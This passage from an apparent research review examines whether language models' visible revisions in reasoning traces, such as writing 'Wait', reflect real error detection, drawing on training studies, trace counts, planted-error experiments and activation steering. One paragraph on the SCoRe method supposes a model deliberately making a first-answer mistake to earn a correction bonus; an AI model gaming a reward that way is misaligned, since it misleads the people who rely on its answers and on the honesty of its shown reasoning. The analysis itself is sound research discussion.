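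The model recovered from at least one mistake in 231 of the 240 combinations of model copy and problem set, with six problem sets in all. One recovery is an easy threshold to meet, but recoveries became more common with more pre-training. The study also counts any right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the mistake, so a model that ignores the faulty working and solves the problem again is counted as reflecting.

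The models were worse at correcting their own mistakes, doing so at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, how often they acknowledged a mistake rose steadily with pre-training (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of computing power). The share they then got right rose much less reliably (0.26). Low scores are unsurprising, because the researchers kept only problems that every copy of a given size had failed. Still, a verbal habit could plausibly begin this way, with a model learning to write that it has made a mistake before it can reliably correct one.

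In these tests the researchers supplied the word "Wait". Base models also write such phrases unprompted, as Liu and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V3-Base, but the wording varies by model family. The Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" or "re-examine", while the Llama models tended to write "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the models' pre-training data.

Kou and colleagues could identify more precisely when "wait" became common in OLMo-3, a later model in the same series. The model wrote the word about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pre-training and 4.03 times after mid-training, a second stage on more selective data that included reasoning traces. OLMo-3 had therefore learned to write "wait" by imitation before any outcome reward could encourage it.

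Imitated behaviour can still make a large difference to what reinforcement learning achieves. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with low scores, but after the same training Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

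Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at roughly 30–35%, so extra length alone wasn't enough. During training, checking and backtracking became more common, while the other two behaviours in the examples became less common: setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

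Countdown is an unusually good setting for rechecking answers because the target is given. A player aiming for 32 can see that 31 is wrong and needs changing, and is unlikely to abandon 32 after reaching it. In most problems, the model has no target to check its answer against.

### Whether training produces habit or discrimination

The calculation above predicts that reinforcement learning should strengthen useful second looks and remove harmful ones. The evidence is mixed, partly because models can improve without the usual words. Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that almost never used "wait". Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the 18 runs the models still almost never used the word, and no other phrase on the researchers' list took its place.

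This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues, who regard checking and backtracking as preconditions for improvement, but they counted behaviours, whereas Kou and colleagues counted words. Late in its Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, a kind of checking that a word count would miss.

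In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to write "Wait," by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with the word, then trained it with GRPO. At first the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps it never wrote it in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. At the start, nearly half of its answers hit the length limit and received no reward, which worked like a severe length penalty. But "wait" also vanished in a repeat with a much higher limit. When the researchers used "Next," instead, about 12% of it remained. So training seems to have removed decorative phrases in general, and "wait" most completely.

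In OLMo-3, by contrast, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens under one published training recipe that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. To find out what triggered the word, Kou and colleagues gave the model pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after sound steps | Difference |
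|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 27.2 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 48.3 points |

The last column is the detection measure from the previous section, applied to the word "wait" instead of a change of answer. It rose by 21 points, so the word became more closely tied to errors, as we would expect if training rewards discrimination. But the habit also grew, since the model wrote "wait" after a quarter of the sound passages, slightly more often than before.

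The phrase also became more worn. The model increasingly dropped the comma and wrote "wait" several times in a row, and the sentences that began with it shrank from about 12 words to 6. This looks like a mechanical routine, and Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors. It didn't. (English speakers wore "God be with you" down to "goodbye" and still use it when they part.)

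These figures come from a single training run, and the outcome depends on how the model is trained. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, and it used "wait" slightly less often. OLMo-3 was trained first on worked traces and then with reinforcement learning, and the second stage barely changed how well its revision markers separated errors from sound steps. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and found that changes of approach did not become more frequent.

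### Rewarding revision directly

Developers can also reward the revision itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems. The model answered each problem, was told to correct any error there might be, and answered again. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because it fixed about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. A habit of always revising would therefore lower this model's accuracy by 11.2 points.

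Fine-tuning the model on its own successful corrections led it to change even more right answers to wrong ones, probably because every example showed a wrong answer becoming right and none showed a right answer left unchanged. A model trained on a similar set with such examples added stopped changing its answers altogether.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer also led the model to keep its first answer most of the time. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to give the best possible answer at once and then repeat it. The second strategy is easier to learn, but it doesn't help when the model gets a new problem wrong.

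Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answers while a penalty keeps its first answers close to what they were before. In the second, it trains on both answers, with a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Going from wrong to right earns α, going from right to wrong loses α, and no change in correctness earns nothing. After this training, the model got 60.0% right the first time and 64.4% the second. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed only 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Most of the improvement in its revisions therefore came from learning when to leave an answer alone. An outcome reward encourages this only weakly when the model rarely changes right answers to wrong ones.

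In theory, the bonus could lead a model to make a mistake on purpose and then correct it. A model that is right both times gets a total reward of 2, while one that starts wrong and ends right gets 1 + α, which is more if α is above 1. The rise in first-answer accuracy suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. But rewarding visible corrections gives a model a reason to produce them other than having made a real mistake, so they are weaker evidence of a change of mind.

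Whether the method works also depends on the model. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that SCoRe's training stalled in small Qwen and Llama models, and suggests that a pass-or-fail reward gave them too little to learn from. Its alternative reward rises with each additional test the second program passes and falls with each new failure.

More recent work rewards checking as a separate skill. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) observes that even models that solve problems well often struggle to tell whether their own solutions are right. Its developers therefore had the model judge its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Because judging is easier than solving and usually earns more reward, they concentrated on hard cases and tied the influence of the judgements to the quality of the solutions, to discourage shortcuts. The model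 learned faster and solved problems better. This reward is closer to what we want from reconsideration, because the model has to judge whether an answer is right and gets no reward just for writing "Wait".

*SVSR* (2026), which trains models to check and correct their reasoning about images, reports that the trained model's answers improve even when it doesn't write out any checks. If so, training a model to revise visibly can also improve whatever it does before it writes, and the number of revisions in its traces will understate what it has learned.

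### Does an origin in reward disqualify a revision?

A revision can be genuine even if the model writes "Wait" because training rewarded it. The reward, like Bratman's habits, explains only why the model rechecks its answers, not why it changed this one. Similarly, a manufacturer installs a smoke alarm to make money, but the alarm goes off because of smoke. The same manufacturer could, for the same reason, make a useless alarm that went off every hour, so the motive doesn't show whether an alarm detects smoke.

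Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, draws a relevant distinction between habits and intelligent capacities. Soldiers learn to slope arms by drill, repeating the movements until they can do them without thinking. They learn marksmanship by training, which includes some drill but also develops their judgement. A skilled person is ready to notice and correct lapses, and adjusts to each case. Instruction produces both habits and skills, and instructors may reward both, so for Ryle the difference lies in how the person then performs.

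The blanket habit in the calculation resembles the product of drill, while reopening only wrong answers resembles a trained capacity. The two can also work together. Ryle's examples of drill include the multiplication tables, and a child who uses them to find the mistake in 54 has still found it. Ryle also thinks skilled people keep learning from each performance, which fits a language model less well because its weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can respond to a lapse within a trace, but it won't be any better at multiplication in the next conversation.

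Fischer and Ravizza also require that a mechanism be the agent's own, which matters for blame but not for whether an error caused a revision. On their account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. It would be hard to show that a model has done this. It may write "I made a mistake", but it could have learned that sentence from its training data.

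Even so, a mechanism that someone else designed can still be an agent's own. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* discusses Fischer's view of two cases involving a man called Plum. In the first, manipulators intervene directly in what Plum does, and Fischer holds that Plum is not responsible because the mechanism isn't his own. In the second, they set up Plum's character at the start of his life and then leave him alone, and Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible. Reinforcement learning is more like the second case because it finishes before the conversation begins, while steering a model's activations halfway through a trace is more like the first.

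Alfred Mele has proposed a stricter condition, under which people are not responsible if someone instilled their values in a way that bypassed their capacity to evaluate those values. Training happens without the model's agreement, so a trained model might fail this test. But a base model may have had little such capacity to bypass, and the same is true of a small child whose parents teach it to check its sums.

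## What recorded traces show about revisions

The simplest way to study revisions is to have models solve many problems and read their traces. Researchers can then count how often models revise and check whether traces with a revision end in the right answer more often than traces without one. Because the researchers don't alter the traces, these counts show how models behave without intervention, but they are weaker evidence of why models revise.

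### How often models revise

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected the most traces, more than a million. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, only on maths. Every 50 training steps, each model attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which set how randomly it picked each token.

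Researchers searched reasoning traces for "shifts". A trace has a shift if it contains both a cue, such as "wait" or "actually", and a material revision, such as a new method or a corrected claim. They used a program to find the cues and OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether the model had made a material revision. Across all the models and puzzles, 6.31% of traces had a shift.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found far more revision. They used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models on six sets of problems, three of which included images. Self-correction appeared in 21–55% of the reasoning models' traces, depending on the problem set, and in 3–15% of traces from comparison models, most of which belonged to the same families as the reasoning models. Reasoning models write more, which gives them more chances to correct themselves,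 but most of the gap remained when the researchers compared traces of similar length.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on maths problems. A language model marked each candidate answer in the traces, and a program checked whether it was right. The researchers call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8–47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

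Those percentages are shares of reflections, so they understate how many traces contain a correction. In a sample of 100 traces, the language model found 426 candidate answers, or about three reflections per trace after the first answer. If 2% of reflections corrected an answer, at most about 6% of traces would contain a correction. Only a reflection that starts from a wrong answer can correct it.

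Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, also examined checks on intermediate results. They used GPT-5 to label each line of traces from four reasoning models. Reflective lines, in which the model commented on its own reasoning, often made up about a third of the trace or more. The researchers distinguish rethinking, which changes the strategy, from rechecking, which verifies a result already derived. In the traces of one model, Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40–58% of reflective lines, and about 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

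Both groups found that models reflect more on easier problems. Long and colleagues found the highest share of reflective lines on MATH-500, the easiest of their four problem sets. They built a system that interrupted a recheck if similar past rechecks had rarely found a mistake, which cut tokens by up to 20.3% with little effect on accuracy. Many of these checks therefore look like the indiscriminate checking that an outcome reward can sustain. But even a checker that caught every error would mostly confirm results if most of them were right.

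### What counts as a revision

The four studies count different things, so their percentages are not four estimates of the same quantity.

| Study | What counts as a revision | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | A cue word plus a material change of plan or claim | 6.31% of traces |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | Any revision or correction of an earlier step or claim | 21–55% of reasoning models' traces |
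| Kang and colleagues | A change from one candidate answer to the next | Under 10% of reflections |
| Long and colleagues | A recheck that finds a mistake in an earlier result | About 5–15% of rechecks |

The pens trace counts as a revision under the last three definitions. If the model had instead written "7 × 8 = 54. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so 44 are left," Long and colleagues would still count a correction, but Kang and colleagues would not, because 44 would be the first candidate answer. A model that usually corrects its errors before stating an answer would therefore score well on Long and colleagues' count and badly on Kang and colleagues'.

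D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instructed GPT-4o to be conservative in identifying shifts because "these events are rare", and they recorded no shift in uncertain cases. Their maths prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens, which left the model few opportunities to change course. Nyandwi and colleagues allowed at least 8,192.

People also disagree about what counts as a shift. Six volunteers judged whether each of 20 traces contained a change in thinking, and pairs of volunteers agreed about 70% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.42. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of volunteers on 18 of the 20 traces. However, the volunteers had instructions to look for a switch of method and ignore small arithmetic fixes, which would exclude the pens trace. GPT-4o's instructions also covered corrections of earlier claims,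 which could include it.

They reserve the term "aha moment" for something narrower. It applies to a problem at a particular checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model from one stage of training, and it has three conditions:

- at every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a threshold, δ₁;
- at every earlier checkpoint, the share of its traces with a shift was below a second threshold, δ₂;
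- at the current checkpoint, k, traces with a shift are right more often than traces in general, by more than a third threshold, δ₃.

The last condition is

Pₖ(right | shift) − Pₖ(right) > δ₃

By default, all three thresholds are 0.125, or one in eight. The model attempts each problem eight times, so one right answer or one shift at any earlier checkpoint rules out an aha moment. Across all the puzzles, the detector flagged 1.79% of samples.

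This definition suits sudden insight during training, but it is a poor test of whether a model changed its mind. If a model caught its mistake in the pens problem at every checkpoint, it would never have an aha moment under this definition, because it would already have shifted at earlier checkpoints. The rarity of aha moments is therefore weak evidence against genuine revision.

The paper gives conflicting figures for DeepSeek-R1's shift rate on MATH-500. The rate is 0.00–0.25% in the main text, depending on temperature, but 4.96% in a later table and 4.70–5.17% in the appendix. The higher figures are more credible because the appendix includes the counts, such as 188 shifts in 4,000 traces, and together these counts give 4.96%. The main text also describes R1's shifts as too few for stable estimates of accuracy, but at the higher rate there are hundreds. R1 was right in 20% of the traces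 with a shift and 54% of those without one.

Even 5% probably understates how often R1 revises in normal use. R1 solved only about half the problems, although Kang and colleagues report that leading models solve more than 95% of this set. This is most likely because R1 received the same prompt as the small models, which set a limit of 750 tokens.

### Whether revised traces end in right answers

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that, among 723,200 traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, those with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for those without one. Shifting therefore appears to greatly reduce accuracy.

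Most of this comes from Rush Hour puzzles. The model shifted on them far more often than on anything else, and it almost never solved them, with or without a shift.

| Puzzle | Traces with a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Rush Hour accounted for about 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without one, so the pooled figures mostly compare attempts at an impossible puzzle with attempts at easier ones. If we weight the accuracy gap within each kind of problem by its share of all traces, the overall gap shrinks from 13.9 points to about 7. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from maths, while in crosswords the traces with a shift were right twice as often as those without one.

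The prompts may also have produced some of the shifts. The Rush Hour prompt required the model to repeat its reasoning until its answer was correct, but the answer was almost never correct. The crossword prompt included a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" for the model to write when a check failed.

Because problems of the same kind also differ in difficulty, the researchers used a regression with problem fixed effects, which compares attempts at the same problem.

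| Model and puzzle | Raw gap (points) | Gap on the same problem (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | +10.5 | +3.3 (could be chance) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | −17.6 | −5.3 |

In maths, more than half of each raw gap disappears when traces on the same problem are compared, so shifts were concentrated on the harder problems. The remaining gaps are still negative and unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is less certain. When the researchers analysed the smallest model's maths traces separately at the three lower temperatures, these same-problem gaps were only 0.3 to 1.1 points.

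By contrast, Nyandwi and colleagues found that on text problems, traces with self-correction were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the rest. They also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, attempt each of 250 maths problems eight times. On the 132 problems where only some attempts contained self-correction, those attempts were right more often than the others, by an average of 26.7 percentage points. The difference was 7.8 points for the version of the model without reasoning training.

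One study finds that revising goes with worse answers to the same problem, and the other finds that it goes with better ones. The choice of models probably explains part of the conflict, since reasoning training more than tripled the difference in Qwen3-4B. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied small general-purpose models after fairly brief GRPO training, which raised the smallest model's maths score only from 31% to 35%. The token limit may matter too, because a model that changes its method with 200 tokens left may not have room to finish.

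### The selection problem

Models don't revise at random. If they tend to revise when an attempt is going badly, traces with a revision will often end in wrong answers even when revising helps. Similarly, people who have recently seen a doctor are less healthy on average than people who haven't.

Suppose a model attempts the pens problem ten times. In eight attempts it writes 56, never revises, and gives the correct answer, 44. In the other two it writes 54, writes that 42 are left, and then revises its answer, to 44 in one trace and 46 in the other. Only half of the traces with a revision are right, compared with all of the traces without one. But both revised traces would have ended in 42 if the model hadn't revised, so revising raised its accuracy from 80% to 90%.

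Comparing the ten attempts at the same problem doesn't remove the bias, because it accounts for the problem's difficulty but not for whether an attempt had already gone wrong. The gaps of 5 to 8 points in maths are therefore compatible with revisions that hurt, help or have no effect.

Another result suggests a selection effect, in which shifts tend to occur on problems that the model finds difficult. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran their models a second time on many problems, with an added prompt to reconsider. For Qwen2.5-7B at the highest temperature, the second attempt was right 45% of the time if the first had contained a shift and 65% of the time if it hadn't.

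Uncertainty is not quite the same as difficulty. The researchers measured it by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In crosswords and Rush Hour, shifts were more common in high-entropy traces, but in maths they were less common in such traces. A model can be quite confident at every step of a calculation and then run into a contradiction.

Their abstract calls shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and says they are not a mechanism for self-correction. But shifts could be symptoms of instability and still be a mechanism for self-correction. A model that revises because it has made a mistake, but usually fails to fix it, would have the same low accuracy.

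Selection of this kind should bias the positive result from Nyandwi and colleagues downward, which makes it more impressive. But other biases could push it up. The researchers acknowledge that whatever puts an attempt on a better path may lead to both self-correction and a right answer. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer to each question, so it could have been more likely to label a passage a correction when the trace ended with that answer.

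Another label suggests that having the right answers affected GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o also labelled whether each model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning. On text problems, it labelled the two as matching in 84.7% of traces with a right answer and 0.6% of traces with a wrong one, a gap it probably could not have produced without using the answers. The gap was smaller for self-correction, which it labelled as present in 27.9% of traces with a right answer and 18.2% of those with a wrong one. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with those of three other models on a set of maths traces and found moderate to strong agreement on self-correction, but all four models had the answers and could share the same bias.

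Nyandwi and colleagues also looked at the 4,778 traces in which GPT-4o had detected at least one failure, such as a factual error or an invalid step. Among these, traces with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without it. This fits the idea that correction matters mainly once something has gone wrong. But the way the failures were detected probably inflates the figure. A judge that has the right answer will search for a failure when a trace ends in a wrong one, but when a trace ends correctly, the judge is most likely to notice an earlier failure if the model pointed it out by writing "Wait, that's wrong". The comparison would therefore often leave out traces that reached the right answer after a silent correction.

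The apparent benefit of self-correction shrinks as models grow. On maths problems with images, traces with self-correction were right more often than traces without it, by 30.0 percentage points in models with 2 billion parameters, 14.2 points at 4 billion and 5.9 points at 32 billion. These figures pool a reasoning model with a comparison model at each size, which exaggerates the fall. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning model was more accurate (72.0% against 53.7%) and self-corrected far more often (in 64.0% of traces against 4.7%). Pooling the two would therefore produce a gap of about 12 points even if self-correction made no difference within either model. At 32 billion, the two models were almost equally accurate, so pooling would produce a gap of only about 1 point. Allowing for this, the benefit still falls from roughly 18 points to 5, perhaps because larger models make fewer mistakes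 to correct.

Models that write longer traces with more reflections tend to be more accurate, but this may be mostly because their first answers are better, not because the reflections correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after the first, second or later candidate answer, up to the sixth. Each set of traces contained the same number of tokens. Training on the longest traces instead of the shortest raised accuracy by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and the extra reflections in the models' own traces contributed about 0.3 points.

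### Making a model look again

One way to avoid the selection problem is to make a model reconsider every problem, whether or not it would have done so by itself. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this by running their models again with the same settings and adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Other experiments insert "wait" in the middle of a trace. On maths, the accuracy of D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's smallest model rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

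Many answers changed from wrong to right and many from right to wrong, which the average doesn't show. The last two columns of the table give the number of changes in each direction divided by the number of answers that could have changed that way.

| Model | Right first time | Right second time | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
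| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. It gained overall because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so even indiscriminate revision helped. Qwen2.5-7B was somewhat selective, correcting wrong answers at twice the rate it made right ones wrong. Llama was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one, and it lost 4.2 points.

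Some of these answers would change without any cue, because a model that answers the same question twice at a temperature above zero will often give different answers. The researchers compared the second run with the first, so their result combines the effect of the added sentence with the effect of answering again.

They also report that the smallest model gained most where it was most uncertain. Accuracy rose 15.4 points on the second run for the fifth of maths attempts with the highest entropy, against 5.8 points for the rest. But only 19.7% of the uncertain attempts were right at first, so there were more errors to fix. Once the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy no longer clearly predicted success on the second run. A smaller experiment with three different wordings of the cue did find a strong link, so it remains unclear whether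 entropy predicts success.

### What recorded traces can test

Recorded traces are more useful for detection than for the other three parts of the test for revising for a reason. Kang and colleagues recorded whether each candidate answer was right and whether the next one differed, so we can compare how often a model changes wrong answers with how often it changes right ones.

The headline figure of 90% can't replace this comparison because it counts together the right and wrong answers that the model kept. A good checker would keep many right answers and few wrong ones.

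Even comparing how often a model changes wrong answers and right ones can mislead. Wrong answers are more common on hard problems, where a model may waver whether or not its answer is correct. It would then change wrong answers more often than right ones without having detected any error. Comparing attempts at the same problem would help, but two attempts that reached different answers may still differ in more than the error.

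The second part is content, or whether the revision depends on which error the model made. Readers can check whether a trace names the actual mistake, and Long and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-5 judge whether a recheck exposed an error. A large collection of traces may also contain attempts at the same problem with different errors, such as 54 in one and 58 in another. Comparing them would show whether the model's objection changes with the error. But recorded traces contain only the errors the model happened to make, and a capable model may make too few for this comparison.

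The third part, relevance, is whether a model keeps its answer after a harmless slip. Recorded traces contain such slips, but someone would have to find them and confirm that they made no difference to the answer.

Reading a trace is not enough to establish the fourth part, route, which is whether the new answer comes from the correction the model wrote. On text problems, GPT-4o labeled self-correction in 46% of the traces it classed as lucky guesses (right answers reached by faulty reasoning), but in only 24% of those it classed as sound. A right answer that follows a correction may therefore have come from somewhere else. The words "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so 44 are left" look the same whether the model subtracted 12 from the 56 it had just written or already had 44.

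## What models do when an error is planted in their reasoning

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with recorded traces by writing the mistake themselves. In the pens example, they would start the model's trace with "7 × 8 = 54" and see whether it ends with 42 or 44. Because they choose where the errors go, the faulty traces don't come mainly from problems that are hard for the model. This design comes closest to testing what the model would have written if the first line had been "7 × 8 = 56".

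The basic procedure is:

1. Take a problem and the opening of a trace, which may come from the model under test or from another writer.
2. Make one step wrong and delete everything after it.
3. Let the model continue as if it had written every word so far.
4. Compare the result with a run in which nobody altered the step.

### Errors that the trace never corrects

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-4B and three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They gave GPT-5 each problem with its correct answer and asked it to write the opening of a solution. The opening had to sound natural, make an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible step, and stop there. They put this opening at the start of each model's trace. A small checking model then judged separately whether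 the trace reached the right result and whether the answer after the trace was right.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text includes "3 + 4 = 6". The 32-billion-parameter model continues from there, works out that 10 eggs remain and ends its trace at $20. In its answer to the user, it then adds 3 and 4 correctly and gets $18, without mentioning the 6 or the $20.

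This is a silent correction, meaning a right final answer after an error that the trace never corrects in words. On GSM8K, the R1 models made silent corrections in 55–78% of cases, while their traces recovered in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500 the silent share was 41–59%. Qwen3-4B behaved differently. Its trace recovered in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500, and it made silent corrections in 20.1% of cases on GSM8K. (For MATH-500, the paper gives its silent share as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.)

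Phan and colleagues describe the recoveries in the trace as explicit, but they counted them by checking the trace's result. A trace that reached $18 would therefore count even if nothing in it identified the 6 as an error.

If silent corrections are responses to the error, a model can be sensitive to a mistake without stating a change of mind. Counting revision markers would then miss most of the R1 models' corrections, and someone who read only Janet's trace would expect the wrong answer.

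### Correcting the slip or solving the problem again

Phan and colleagues tested two other explanations. The models might have memorised the answers, since both sets of problems are public, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and names. Alternatively, the models might ignore the faulty trace and solve the problem again when they write the answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question in one version and made the answer begin "Based on my thinking above," in another. They also tried closing the trace immediately after the error. The table gives the percentage of problems the models answered correctly after a trace that was still wrong.

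| Model | Standard test | New problems | Question hidden | Answer refers to trace | Trace closed after slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 8 billion | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 67.3 |
| R1, 14 billion | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 77.6 |
| R1, 32 billion | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 80.5 |

The new problems make memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Phan and colleagues also conclude that the models don't simply bypass the trace, but their tests don't rule out that the models solve the problem again. Even with the question hidden, the trace about Janet still contains the 3 eggs she eats and the 4 more she uses. The model can add these numbers again without detecting that the 6 was wrong. Telling it to rely on the trace doesn't prevent this either.

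The last column suggests that re-solving is common. Qwen3-4B got 80.5% of the problems right when the trace closed straight after the slip, but only about 63%, counting both kinds of correction, when it could continue reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. So the reasoning between the slip and the answer did little to repair the slip, and it apparently made Qwen3-4B less accurate. The model's answer about Janet's eggs is also almost the same whether it follows the faulty trace or the model's own sound one. Both versions set out the eggs laid, the eggs used, the eggs for sale and the earnings, as if the model were solving the problem for the first time.

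Phan and colleagues found that silent correction almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes. It occurred in at most 1.9% of ordinary runs. That percentage includes the many runs with nothing to correct, but even among traces that ended wrong, the answer was right in only about one in nine at best. They infer that the models don't use their critical ability on natural errors. Re-solving would produce the same contrast. GPT-5's slips fall on sums that the models can do, so a second attempt usually succeeds, whereas a model that has just failed a problem by itself is likely to fail it again. (The figures also leave out natural errors that a model corrected within its trace, because those traces ended right.)

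Re-solving can't explain all the results, though. A model that ignored its trace would do equally well with or without a planted slip, but every model did worse with one, so the faulty trace must have influenced some answers. The 32-billion-parameter model got 94.5% of the ordinary problems right but at most about 80% of those with a slip. Some of the loss may occur because a total on the last line can bias the answer towards that total, whatever the working contains.

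Silent correction scores high on the detection measure, but so would re-solving the problem without noticing the error. The 32-billion-parameter model gave a final answer that differed from its trace's result in 74% of runs with a planted error and in about 0.5% of ordinary runs whose trace had ended with the right answer. The evidence best fits the view that R1 models usually solve the problem afresh when they write the answer and are sometimes misled by the trace. If so, most silent corrections come from solving the problem again and have little to do with the planted error.

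### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for silent correction in the models' activations. For 1,000 GSM8K problems, they set out to pair an ordinary run with a planted-error run whose trace was wrong but whose answer was right. They averaged the activations over the words of each final answer and took the mean difference between the two kinds of run:

v = mean(h_planted − h_ordinary)

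They call v the critique vector. They found that it makes words such as "Wait", "but" and "however" more likely in the 32-billion-parameter model, and words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" more likely in Qwen3-4B.

To steer a model, the researchers added α × v to its activations, where a positive α strengthens the signal and a negative one weakens it. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to just above 50% with α = −1. The 77% baseline was higher than in the earlier test, probably because the researchers used a more random sampling setting. With α = 1, models also caught about 5 percentage points more of the errors in ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions written by others and checked by human experts. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" instead had small and inconsistent effects.

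In one example, the planted text gives 5 × 8 as 30. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter model double-checks by adding 70 and 30, gets the expected total of 100, and keeps its wrong answer. With steering, it identifies the mistake, writing that 5 × 8 is actually 40, and corrects the answer.

It is less clear what the vector represents, because the two kinds of run differ in whether the trace is faulty as well as in whether the model recovered. A probe trained to separate them did so almost perfectly, but it also classified 64–68% of the planted-error runs that ended in a wrong answer as "recovered". Phan and colleagues regard this as close to chance, but a probe that responded only to recovery would have classified very few of those runs that way, so this one was probably responding to the faulty trace too. A second probe, which compared recovered and unrecovered runs that all contained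 planted errors, scored 0.89–0.99 on GSM8K, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even this doesn't show that the model detected the error before correcting it. The activations come from the final answer, and in Janet's case the model has by then written that 3 + 4 = 7, so they could reflect the mismatch between the answer and the trace.

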